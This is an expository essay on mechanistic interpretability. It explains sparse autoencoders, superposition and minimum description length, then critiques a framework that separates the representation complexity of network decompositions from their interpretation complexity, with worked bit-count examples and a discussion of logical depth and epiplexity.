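# Representation complexity and interpretation complexity in compressed neural network decompositions

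## Decompositions, features and description length

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually start by breaking a network into parts. A *decomposition* describes a network as parts and the connections between them, and any network has many decompositions. Some methods look for the decomposition that takes the fewest bits to write down, in the hope that it will also be the easiest for a person to understand.

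That hope can fail, because a short text is not always easy to read. Web developers routinely run their programs through a minifier, which deletes comments and line breaks and replaces descriptive names with single letters. The minified program behaves the same and takes up less space, but hardly anyone can read it. A stenographer's notes are shorter than the speech they record, but only people who have learned the symbols can read them. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make the same point about networks in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They distinguish how much it takes to write a decomposition down (representation complexity) from how much it takes to translate its parts into terms a given reader understands (interpretation complexity). Reducing representation complexity sometimes reduces interpretation complexity too, and sometimes increases it.

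### Taking a network apart

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the multipliers in the sums, called *weights*, and they stay fixed afterwards. The lists passed between layers, called *activations*, change with every input. A neuron is a single position in such a list. Developers design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so neither weights nor activations come with labels.

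*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three stages: decomposing the network into simpler parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions.

Neural networks are hard to decompose because neurons, layers and attention heads (the units that move information between words in a language model) make poor parts, even though they look like natural ones. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads have the same problem.

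Researchers often describe a part by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what those inputs have in common, but this can mislead. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues recount, human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in the activations of BERT, an early language model, depending on which dataset the examples came from. A description is therefore only a hypothesis until somebody tests it, for instance by predicting what will happen when the part is switched off. One team went further and replaced the curve detectors it had explained in an image model with simple handmade versions.

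A short description can be hard to read because a method that selects a decomposition by its description length does so before anyone has described the parts. Whoever describes them must then work with the parts the method chose, which may be simple but unfamiliar. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People would do the sum with ordinary carrying, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

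### Features as directions

If neurons are the wrong parts, what are the right ones? The most common answer is *features*: properties of the input that the activations encode, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the strength of the feature corresponds to the distance along that direction. With feature strengths f₁, f₂, … and directions w₁, w₂, …, the activation vector h is a plain sum:

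h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if a single direction encoded gender. This pattern does not hold reliably. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one popular set of embeddings scored 75% on an early test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

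Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a particular feature that fails the test. They conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

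An experiment with the board game Othello shows that how simple a network's activations look can depend on the features used to describe them. Researchers trained a network on game records and then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, to read off the state of the board. They first tried probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone, which were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy.

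### Superposition

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Superposition* is the use of such overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in small networks trained on artificial data. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

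Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so if two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, a reading along one of them gives 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31 instead of 1 (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Such errors are tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

An even smaller example, from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, stores two on-off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If only f₁ is on, h is 1; if only f₂ is on, h is −1. A ReLU applied to h recovers f₁, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers f₂. This readout fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and h is 0. If the features are independent and each is on for one input in twenty, this happens for one input in 400, and the ReLU readout accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature.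 The best linear readout accounts for at most 50%, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature. In the terms of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), this code has linear representation, because the activations are sums of feature directions, but not linear accessibility, because a linear map cannot read each feature back.

Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic, but its role is less certain in large language models than in toy models. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

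### What a sparse autoencoder does

If a network stores thousands of overlapping features, researchers need a way to separate them. The most popular is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. An ordinary autoencoder first compresses the input into a shorter list of numbers. In an SAE, as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) explains, this intermediate list can be longer than the input, but only a few of its entries can be nonzero at once.

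The procedure runs as follows. An encoder turns the activation vector h into the long, mostly empty list z. A decoder then rebuilds h by adding up directions from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by its entry in z, plus a constant offset. Training adjusts encoder and dictionary together to make the following sum small:

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (penalty on the size or number of the entries in z)

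The multiplier λ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for sparsity. One public SAE for GPT-2, a small language model with activation vectors of 768 numbers, has a dictionary of 25,000 directions and uses about 65 of them at a time.

Some of the resulting dictionary entries are easy to interpret. An SAE trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning that entry up steered the model's output towards the bridge. But the training objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that separate evidence is needed to show that an entry has a clear meaning or takes part in the network's computation. The dictionary also depends on the training data. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained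 on general web text tend to lack a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one. Reconstruction is imperfect too. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries, the model's language-modelling performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Measuring length in bits

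To compare decompositions by length, one needs a definition of length. Information theory supplies it by way of probability. A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each possible message, and short strings are scarce: there are only two of length one and four of length two. A good code therefore saves them for the likely messages. Under the best code for a given probability distribution, a message with probability P takes

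−log₂ P

bits. A message with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs 3. The correspondence also runs the other way. By a result called Kraft's inequality, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, restate, the values of 2 raised to minus the code length, added up over all messages, cannot exceed 1. Choosing a code thus amounts to choosing a probability distribution, and making some messages cheaper makes others dearer.

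The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle turns this into a way of choosing between explanations. In its simplest form, the two-part code, the sender first describes a model and then describes the data with the model's help:

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model)

The best model is the one with the smallest total description length. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) uses long strings of binary digits as examples, including one with about four times as many 0s as 1s. A short string of this kind might have 100 digits, of which 20 are 1s in no particular order.

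| Model | L(model) | L(data given model) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin produced each digit | 0 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| A coin that gives 1 a fifth of the time produced each digit | 6.7 bits | 72.2 bits | 78.9 bits |
| The string is exactly this one, digit by digit | 100 bits | 0 bits | 100 bits |

In the middle row, each 1 takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and each 0 takes log₂ (5/4), or about 0.32 bits. Stating the bias takes another 6.7 bits, enough to specify one of the 101 possible counts of 1s. The table omits the bit or two needed to say which kind of model follows. The biased coin gives the shortest total description because the model captures the string's one regularity and the data term encodes the remaining random detail.

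Grünwald's version of MDL is lossless, meaning the receiver must recover the data exactly. Interpretability researchers usually accept some error, because an explanation that reproduced every quirk of a network would be as unwieldy as the network. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a two-part message, made up of the sparse lists and the decoder that expands them, and look for the shortest message that keeps the error below a set tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues also fix the tolerance in advance and minimise length. They can do so because a network's weights are fully known, with no measurement noise to guard against.

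The choice of tolerance matters a great deal. If the receiver of the 100-digit string accepts 20 wrong digits, the message "all zeros" is enough. That message is very short, but it leaves out every 1.

### Length depends on the code

An object has a description length only relative to a code. Grünwald observes that once we have the data, we can always design a code that assigns the single digit "1" to exactly those data. The table above would look different under a code that reserved a short string for that particular sequence.

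For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print a given dataset differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for two-part codes that are general enough. These results only partly remove the dependence on the choice of language, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case, and the constant may be larger than the difference in length between the two descriptions being compared. Encoding a neural network requires choosing how many digits of each weight to send, and Yang and colleagues note that this choice alone shifts the balance between the two parts of the code.

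In response to the objection that the choice of code is arbitrary, Grünwald argues that more refined forms of MDL prescribe a specific code. This holds for well-behaved families of statistical models. It helps much less with explanations meant for people, because their complexity depends on the reader's goals and prior knowledge, as Gauderis and colleagues concede.

### Why researchers settled for short descriptions

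The practical reason is that understanding is very hard to optimise directly. Training a network, or an SAE, means making millions of tiny adjustments, each using a derivative to determine which way to move. Ratings of how understandable a feature is have no derivatives, whether they come from people or from language models standing in for them. They are also slow and expensive to collect, as Ayonrinde and colleagues point out. A count of bits, or a smooth approximation to it, can be computed at every step.

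The minimum description length (MDL) principle gives a more principled reason to expect short descriptions to be readable. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states it as the claim that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of them. The reasoning is that any regularity in the data allows compression, so the shortest description captures the regularities. If people look for the same regularities when they try to understand something, they should find short descriptions readable.

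Researchers first used sparsity as a proxy for interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparsity stops tracking interpretability when researchers optimize for it strongly enough. They suggest that description length might be a better target, but acknowledge that no proxy may be good enough.

MDL theory does not guarantee that a short description is easy to interpret, because it considers only the lengths of codes. Suppose two people number the same 50,000 words, one alphabetically and the other at random. Both numberings can identify any word with 16 bits, so their description lengths are identical, but a person can find a word far faster in the alphabetical list.

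## Representation complexity, interpretation complexity and the rule that weighs them

A measure can distinguish the two numberings of the word list only if it counts the reader's work as well as the length of the code. A reader with an ordinary dictionary can turn the alphabetical numbers back into words with a one-line rule. For the random numbers, the reader needs a table that matches each one to its word, and even the most compact version of that table takes about 708,000 bits. Gauderis and colleagues similarly measure a decomposition by adding its length to the length of the map that turns its parts into terms the reader understands.

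### Boxes, wires and labels

The framework comes from category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, but a drawing conveys most of it. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) draw a model as boxes joined by wires. Each box is a process that turns inputs into outputs, and each wire carries a value from one box to the next. The drawing shows how the boxes are connected but not what they compute, so the same drawing can represent a neural network, a probabilistic model or a quantum circuit. Specifying what each box computes gives a working model. In a neural network, a box might contain a matrix of weights, which computes several weighted sums at once, or a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

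A diagram with filled boxes is enough to run the model, but it has no labels. Tull and colleagues therefore treat an interpretation as an addition to the diagram that maps its wires and boxes to terms people understand. In their example, a reader labels one wire of an image model "brightness", then adds that 0 means dark and 1 means bright. The map is usually partial, because many wires and boxes never get a label. Decision trees and small linear models are easy to read because their designers build them from quantities that already have names. One can also draw a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, in boxes and wires, but its attention heads don't have names to begin with.

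Gauderis and colleagues label each box using two maps, one from its place in the diagram and one from the function inside it, and require the two labels to agree. Labels based on place alone could be wrong about what a box does, and two boxes with identical contents might get different names because they sit in different layers. If labels were based only on behaviour, they would describe what the network does but not how it does it. Agreement is not enough, since the label "a mathematical function" fits every box. They therefore also require that a reader can rebuild each box's function from its label, to within a set tolerance.

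### The two lengths

With the diagram in hand, the definitions are short:

L_rep = L(wiring) + L(component 1) + L(component 2) + …

L_int = L(map from the components to the reader's terms)

Gauderis and colleagues add the representation complexity, L_rep, to the interpretation complexity, L_int, and call the sum the *compositional description length*. It is like the length of a message that contains a wiring diagram, the contents of its boxes and a glossary. The component terms are summed over distinct boxes, so a box that the network uses a hundred times adds its contents to the total only once, and further uses lengthen only the wiring diagram.

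In a summary for a workshop on creativity, Gauderis and colleagues call representation complexity objective and interpretation complexity subjective. Representation complexity is objective only once somebody has fixed the code. Interpretation complexity grows with the distance between what the components compute and the concepts the reader already has, so a radiologist and a programmer would need different glossaries for the same model of X-ray images. Gauderis and colleagues give no procedure for measuring the length of either glossary and report no value of L_int for any network.

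The aim is to shorten the total without changing the network's function. This approach draws on the computer scientist Robert Kowalski's description of an algorithm as logic plus control. A programmer can speed up a program by changing how it runs (the control) without changing what it computes (the logic). In a neural network, the function corresponds to the logic and the diagram to the control, but the goal is a readable program, whereas Kowalski wanted a fast one. A *compressive refinement* is a change to the diagram that preserves the function within a tolerance and does not raise L_rep.

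### Is the sum an upper bound?

Gauderis and colleagues prove that the explanation of a network is never longer than L_rep + L_int. Let F be the function that the whole network computes and E the explanation of the network in the reader's terms. The proof has three steps:

1. L(E) = L(translation of F)
2. L(translation of F) ≤ L(F) + L(glossary)
3. L(F) ≤ L(wiring) + L(component 1) + L(component 2) + …

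Chaining them gives L(E) ≤ L_rep + L_int.

The equality in step 1 restates the requirement that the two ways of labelling agree, so it holds by definition, provided the labels cover the whole diagram. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that real interpretations are partial. With a partial interpretation, there is no explanation of the whole network whose length one could bound.

The two inequalities are standard facts about *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists both among the basic properties of this measure. Up to a constant that does not depend on the objects, transforming an object adds at most the length of the transformation to its complexity, and describing two objects together takes no more bits than describing them separately. The proof has a problem because it applies the inequalities to something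 slightly different from Kolmogorov complexity.

Step 2 uses the glossary to translate F, the function of the whole network, but L_int counts only the bits needed to translate the components. A glossary with entries for a dog detector and a brown detector has no entry for a network that contains both. The reader also needs a rule for building the explanation of the whole from the explanations of the parts. Gauderis and colleagues remark in a footnote that both labelling maps would ideally preserve the structure of the diagram. This would supply such a rule, but the proof does not count its length. The omission does little harm if one rule serves for every decomposition, because every total is then short by the same constant. But if the labels combine differently in each network, the sum leaves out some of the bits needed to explain that network.

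Step 3 fails for the codes people use in practice. In the worked example below, the function of a small classifier takes 2,048 bits as a single matrix, while the wiring and components of one decomposition take 1,824 bits together. The whole therefore takes more bits than its parts plus the wiring, which violates the inequality, and the same is true of any decomposition that shortens the description. The step holds only if L(F) is the length of the shortest description in any form, which no general procedure can find.

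A weaker version of the theorem still holds despite both problems. Somebody who has the wiring, the contents of the boxes, the glossary and a rule for combining labels can work out the explanation. The shortest description of the explanation is therefore no longer than the computed sum plus a constant for the rule and the decoding. This constant hardly matters for a network with billions of weights, but in a toy example where two decompositions differ by 80 bits, it could easily be larger than the difference.

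### The parsimony criterion

Suppose a compressive refinement changes L_rep to L_rep′ and L_int to L_int′. The new total is no larger than the old one if

L_rep′ + L_int′ ≤ L_rep + L_int.

Moving one term to each side gives

L_rep − L_rep′ ≥ L_int′ − L_int.

Gauderis and colleagues call this second line the *parsimony criterion*, which requires the bits saved in writing the decomposition down to at least match the bits added to the glossary. They present it as a consequence of the upper bound, but it follows from the definition of the sum alone and would hold even if the bound were false. It is still useful, because anyone who applies it has to count the bits added to the glossary as well as the bits saved. The glossary can grow a lot, for example in the refinements they mention that replace linearly alignable components, whose meaning can be recovered with a linear map, with nonlinear ones.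 They hope to prevent this by choosing a code in which a shorter description never goes with a harder interpretation.

Meeting the criterion does not guarantee a shorter explanation, because the criterion compares only upper bounds on the explanations' lengths. Suppose a refinement lowers the total from 2,000 bits to 1,800, but the shortest possible explanation grows from 900 bits to 1,200. The refinement meets the criterion even though the explanation is 300 bits longer. To guarantee an improvement, the new total would have to fall to the true length of the old explanation, which in this example means a drop of 1,100 bits, from 2,000 to 900.

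Two-part codes have the same difficulty. In *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, Adriaans and Vitányi study searches that repeatedly replace one code with a shorter one. They measure how well a model fits by how typical the data are among the data the model allows. The shortest code belongs to a model with almost the best fit, but the fit can swing between good and bad during the search. A shorter code is guaranteed to improve the fit only if the reduction in length is greater than the excess length of the old model's program plus a small margin. The excess is how much longer that program is than the shortest program for the same model, and in general it cannot be computed.

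Adriaans and Vitányi compare the search to a jigsaw puzzle. Alice starts by sorting the pieces by colour, and Bob by shape. Both create order, but pieces of similar colour are more likely to fit together, so only Alice gets closer to the finished picture. Bob has to undo his sorting before he can go on.

A refinement that keeps the network's function exactly changes neither F nor its translation, which is the explanation E. The old and new diagrams therefore have the same explanation, and the refinement can only tighten the bound on its length. The refinement shortens the derivation, which consists of the wiring, contents and glossary from which a reader works out the explanation. A researcher who wants to know how a network reaches its outputs presumably wants the derivation, which is a good reason to treat L_rep + L_int as a measure in its own right and put little weight on its role as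 a bound.

### The animal-and-colour classifier

Gauderis and colleagues compute L_rep for a small linear classifier. It takes 64 input features and produces four scores, two for animals and two for colours. The input arrives on three wires carrying 8, 24 and 32 features. The code uses 8 bits for each parameter (here, each weight) and 16 bits for each box or wire.

The simplest decomposition is one dense box with one input wire and one output wire. The *entangled* decomposition has three boxes. A shared box reduces the features on the first two wires to four numbers, an animal head reads those four numbers, and a colour head reads them together with the 32 features on the third wire. In the *refined* decomposition, the colour head reads only the third wire.

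| Decomposition | Weights | Boxes and wires | L_rep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4 × 64 = 256 | 3 | 2,048 + 48 = 2,096 bits |
| Entangled | 128 + 8 + 72 = 208 | 10 | 1,664 + 160 = 1,824 bits |
| Refined | 128 + 8 + 64 = 200 | 9 | 1,600 + 144 = 1,744 bits |

The last step saves 80 bits, 16 for the wire from the shared box to the colour head and 64 for the eight weights that the colour head applied to the shared numbers. If cutting the wire leaves the function unchanged, those eight weights had no effect, and in the simplest case they were all zero. The saving therefore comes largely from having encoded each zero with the same 8 bits as any other weight. This encoding wastes even more bits on the dense box, where half of the 256 weights are zeros because the animal scores don't depend on the third wire and the colour scores don't depend on the first two.

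The refined decomposition can be shortened. The shared box and the animal head are both linear, so they can be merged into a single linear map, which replaces 128 + 8 weights with 2 × 32 = 64. The classifier then has two boxes and five wires, and L_rep is 1,024 + 112 = 1,136 bits, 608 fewer than for the refined version. Merging also removes the four shared numbers. If a reader could have named them, say as stripes or ear length, the account of how the classifier recognises an animal loses a step, and L_rep does not measure that loss.

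The direction of the inequality depends on the constants in the code, although Gauderis and colleagues, who call their code naive, say the constants matter less than the direction. If each box or wire takes w bits instead of 16, the totals change as follows.

| Decomposition | L_rep in bits | w = 16 | w = 60 | w = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 + 3w | 2,096 | 2,228 | 2,288 |
| Entangled | 1,664 + 10w | 1,824 | 2,264 | 2,464 |
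| Refined | 1,600 + 9w | 1,744 | 2,140 | 2,320 |
| Merged | 1,024 + 7w | 1,136 | 1,444 | 1,584 |

The entangled version beats the dense box only if w is below about 54.9 bits, and the refined version does so only if w is below about 74.7 bits. Specifying a wire's two ends among a million boxes takes about 40 bits, which is below both limits, so the published order still holds at that value of w. The refined version beats the entangled one for any w, because it saves 64 + w bits.

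To conclude that the refined model has the more concise explanation, Gauderis and colleagues need L_int as well as L_rep. They assert that separating the colour head from the animal pathway does not raise L_int, but they did not write a glossary or consult a reader to check this. The assertion is plausible here because the colour head computes what it did before, with one fewer connection to explain.

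If the last step had instead added 100 bits to the glossary while saving 80, the total would have risen by 20 bits and the refinement would have failed. A glossary can easily grow by 100 bits, which is only enough for twelve letters at the usual 8 bits per character.

Whether the refinement passes also depends on how precisely the code records the weights. At 16 bits per weight, the same step saves 8 × 16 + 16 = 144 bits, which exceeds the 100 extra bits of glossary, so the refinement passes even though the network and the reader are unchanged. The break-even point is 10.5 bits per weight. Higher precision increases the saving without lengthening the glossary, so someone who wanted a particular refinement to pass could record the weights to more digits.

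### Wiring against components

Splitting a box simplifies its contents but adds boxes and wires, which also count toward L_rep. If the classifier's dense box were split into a separate box for every weight, the weights would still take 2,048 bits, the boxes would take another 256 × 16 = 4,096 bits, and their output wires would take at least as much again. Gauderis and colleagues are most concerned about diagrams that grow exponentially, because no reader could work through all their interactions.

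Finer splitting also makes errors harder to control. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) bounds how errors build up along a chain of steps. If each of ten steps is off by at most 0.001 and can double any error it receives, the final result may be off by as much as 1.023, so a small error in each box doesn't guarantee a small error in the whole network.

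Gauderis and colleagues use a result about *compositional sparsity* to argue that the wiring stays manageable. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) apply the term to functions that can be assembled from pieces that each read only a small, fixed number of variables. The number of pieces must grow polynomially with the number of inputs d, meaning no faster than some fixed power of d. For example, the product of eight numbers can be computed by multiplying them in pairs, multiplying the results in pairs, and then multiplying the last two, which takes seven pieces with two inputs each.

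The theorem covers an enormous class of functions. Every function that a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. The proof turns its computation into a circuit of logic gates:

1. A machine that runs for T steps corresponds to a circuit with on the order of T log T gates, so a polynomial running time gives a polynomial number of gates.
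2. Some gates may have many inputs. A tree of k − 1 two-input gates can replace any gate with k inputs. An AND gate with 12 inputs, for example, becomes 11 smaller AND gates.
3. The finished circuit has no loops, every gate reads two values, and the number of gates is still polynomial. It therefore meets the definition.

Danhofer and colleagues use the theorem to explain why deep networks can handle inputs with many variables. To approximate a compositionally sparse function of d variables to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters, while a deep network whose layers follow the function's graph needs on the order of dε⁻². For ten variables and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the network with one hidden layer may need ten billion parameters and the deep network needs one thousand.

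### What the sparsity theorem leaves open

A diagram can avoid exponential growth and still be too large to read. The activation vectors of GPT-2 have 768 entries, and a diagram that grew with the cube of that number would have about 453 million boxes. An ordinary network also already meets the definition of compositional sparsity, because a neuron that sums 768 weighted inputs consists of 768 multiplications and 767 additions, each of which reads at most two values. Drawing each operation as a box gives a compositionally sparse diagram that is longer than the original. Similarly, the boxes in the classifier with one box per weight each read very few values, but its L_rep is more than four times that of the dense box. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a *compressive* refinement exists.

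The theorem also does not establish that a trained network uses the sparse decomposition internally, because it concerns only the function, and a function usually has many sparse decompositions. Danhofer and colleagues list as open questions whether stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, discovers such structure without further constraints and, if it does, which decomposition the network learns. They point to some encouraging evidence. Gradient descent can identify, at the input layer, which variables a function depends on. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers traced the answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas through separate internal representations of "Texas" and "capital". This is good evidence of staged computation on one prompt, but it is far from a compact diagram of the whole model.

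The choice of interpretability method affects how much a new diagram can reveal about the original network. Gauderis and colleagues rank existing methods by how closely they must follow that network. *Transcoders*, which replace blocks of a network with sparser substitutes, must match each block separately and so miss regularities that run across several blocks. *Attribution graphs*, which trace how features lead to an output, need only match the whole network's behaviour. They can capture those wider regularities, but a given part of the original may then have no counterpart in the new diagram. A short diagram of this kind could produce the right outputs through a different computation from the network's.

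Finding a sparse decomposition may also be infeasible. Danhofer and colleagues cite a result from cryptography that if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, no efficient procedure can learn every polynomial-size circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. This is a worst-case result, and some families of functions are much easier to learn, particularly those in which simple terms reveal parts of the complicated ones. Examples of each intermediate step would also help, but whoever supplies them must already know the decomposition.

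Interpretability researchers have an advantage over a learner in that setting because they can inspect the weights. Whether this makes the search practical is a separate question of computational complexity. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) observe in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many proposed applications of neural networks depend on whether finding such circuits is feasible.

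Even after somebody has found a sparse decomposition, it may mean nothing to people. Poggio explains that each gate in the proof carries out part of the rule for updating the machine's tape, and that the wires carry information from one tape cell to another over time. Someone who wanted to know how a program recognises dogs would learn very little from a list of tape updates.

The AND gate with 12 inputs shows how much freedom the theorem allows. Suppose it approves a loan if the applicant passes four checks each on identity, income and existing debts. There are 13,749,310,575 ways to arrange 11 two-input gates into a tree that combines the checks. In only 10,125 of them, about one in 1.4 million, are the checks on each topic combined before the topics are combined with each other, so that one wire carries the value "identity confirmed" and two others carry the results for income and debts.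 In nearly all the rest, at least one of these results never appears on any wire, and some wires carry combinations such as "valid passport and no overdue credit card". Every tree has the same number of boxes and wires and uses the same kind of gate throughout, so under the classifier's code the trees all have the same L_rep and differ only in L_int.

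## Why a shorter description can take more work to understand

Two decompositions can have equally long glossaries and still take very different amounts of work to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) borrows an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which directions tell a driver to take every left turn that doesn't lead onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. That instruction could replace a long list of turns, and it contains no unfamiliar words. But the driver has to work out at each junction whether the highway number is prime or the street is named after a president, so the list is much easier to follow even though it is longer.

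### Four costs of interpretation

People who call a component hard to interpret may be referring to the difficulty of discovering what it means, stating that meaning, learning the concepts the statement uses, or working out what follows from it. The network that learned clock arithmetic by a Fourier method presents all four difficulties.

| Cost | In the clock-arithmetic network | Natural unit |
|---|---|---|
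| Discovery | Researchers had to find out from unlabelled weights that the network treats numbers as angles | Hours of research |
| Statement | "Turn each number into an angle, add the angles, turn the result back into a number" | Bits |
| Learning | The reader needs enough trigonometry to see how products of sines and cosines add angles | Hours of study |
| Working out | To get 9 + 7 on a 12-hour clock the network's way, the reader has to multiply sines and cosines | Steps per question |

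Interpretation complexity is the length of the glossary, so it measures how much has to be stated. It reflects a little of the effort of learning, because the glossary has to define any concept the reader lacks, but a definition that takes a minute to read may take weeks to absorb. It doesn't include the effort of finding the glossary or applying it. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing capacity and therefore model people poorly.

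Working out what a dictionary entry represents can take a long time even when its label is short. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people studied two entries from an SAE trained on a bird-photograph dataset. For each entry, they looked at five strongly activating images, named the concept and then estimated the entry's activations. One entry responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. Each label is only a couple of words long, but participants took an average of 25 minutes to study both entries. At that rate, one person would need about 5,200 hours for the GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 entries. Practised researchers may be faster. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) needed about two minutes for each direction they interpreted in the early layers of an image network. At that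 rate, the GPT-2 dictionary would still take more than 800 hours.

### Short programs that take a long time to run

The theory behind description length is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. This measure excludes running time by design, so a program that finishes in a millisecond and one that takes a century count the same if they are equally long.

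Elementary cellular automata show how much this can matter. Each is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns, so eight bits specify a rule completely. Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Rule 30 gives each cell its left neighbour's value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and the opposite of that value otherwise.

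Rules 15 and 30 have the same length, and a reader can state each in a sentence, but rule 15 has a shortcut for working out later steps. Suppose a reader wants to know what a row of 64 cells, joined at the ends, will look like after 48 steps. Each step of rule 15 moves the whole row one place to the right and flips every value. The 48 flips cancel out, so the answer is the original row moved 48 places to the right. For rule 30, the obvious method is to carry out all 48 × 64 = 3,072 updates, which would take about 51 minutes at one update per second.

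Charles Bennett's measure of complexity, *logical depth*, does include time. An object's logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, among programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The allowance s lets in programs that are slightly longer but much faster. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program does little more than print a stored copy. A table of the best moves in every chess endgame with up to seven pieces is deep. A short program can contain the rules of chess and a search procedure, but it has to work through hundreds of trillions of positions to produce the table. A player who needs a move is therefore much better off with the table than with the program.

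Cryptography has a more extreme example. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short string of random bits, the seed, into a much longer string, such as 256 bits into a million. The long string has low Kolmogorov complexity because the seed and the generator together form a short program that produces it. But without the seed, no polynomial-time test can tell the string from a million coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers assume that such generators exist but have not proved it. If one of them produced a network's weights, the network's representation complexity could be tiny, yet a reader who inspected the weights would see only noise.

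### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, adapt the two-part code to an observer with limited time. Let X be a random source of data and T a time limit. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data, and can also draw samples from them, within time T. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂ (1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The total then splits into two quantities:

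- S_T(X) = |P*|, the *epiplexity*, is the structure that the observer can extract.
- H_T(X) = the average of log₂ (1/P*(X)), the *time-bounded entropy*, is what still looks random to that observer.

Finzi and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time observer finds nearly n bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity in the output of a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits into n. An observer with unlimited time would find only k bits of entropy.

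They tested the idea on cellular automata. They trained language models to predict the row 48 steps after a random starting row of 64 cells, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule. They estimated epiplexity from how the prediction error fell during training, since a long and steady fall suggests that a model is absorbing a lot of structure.

| Rule | How training went | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
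|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving as it trained | Medium | High |

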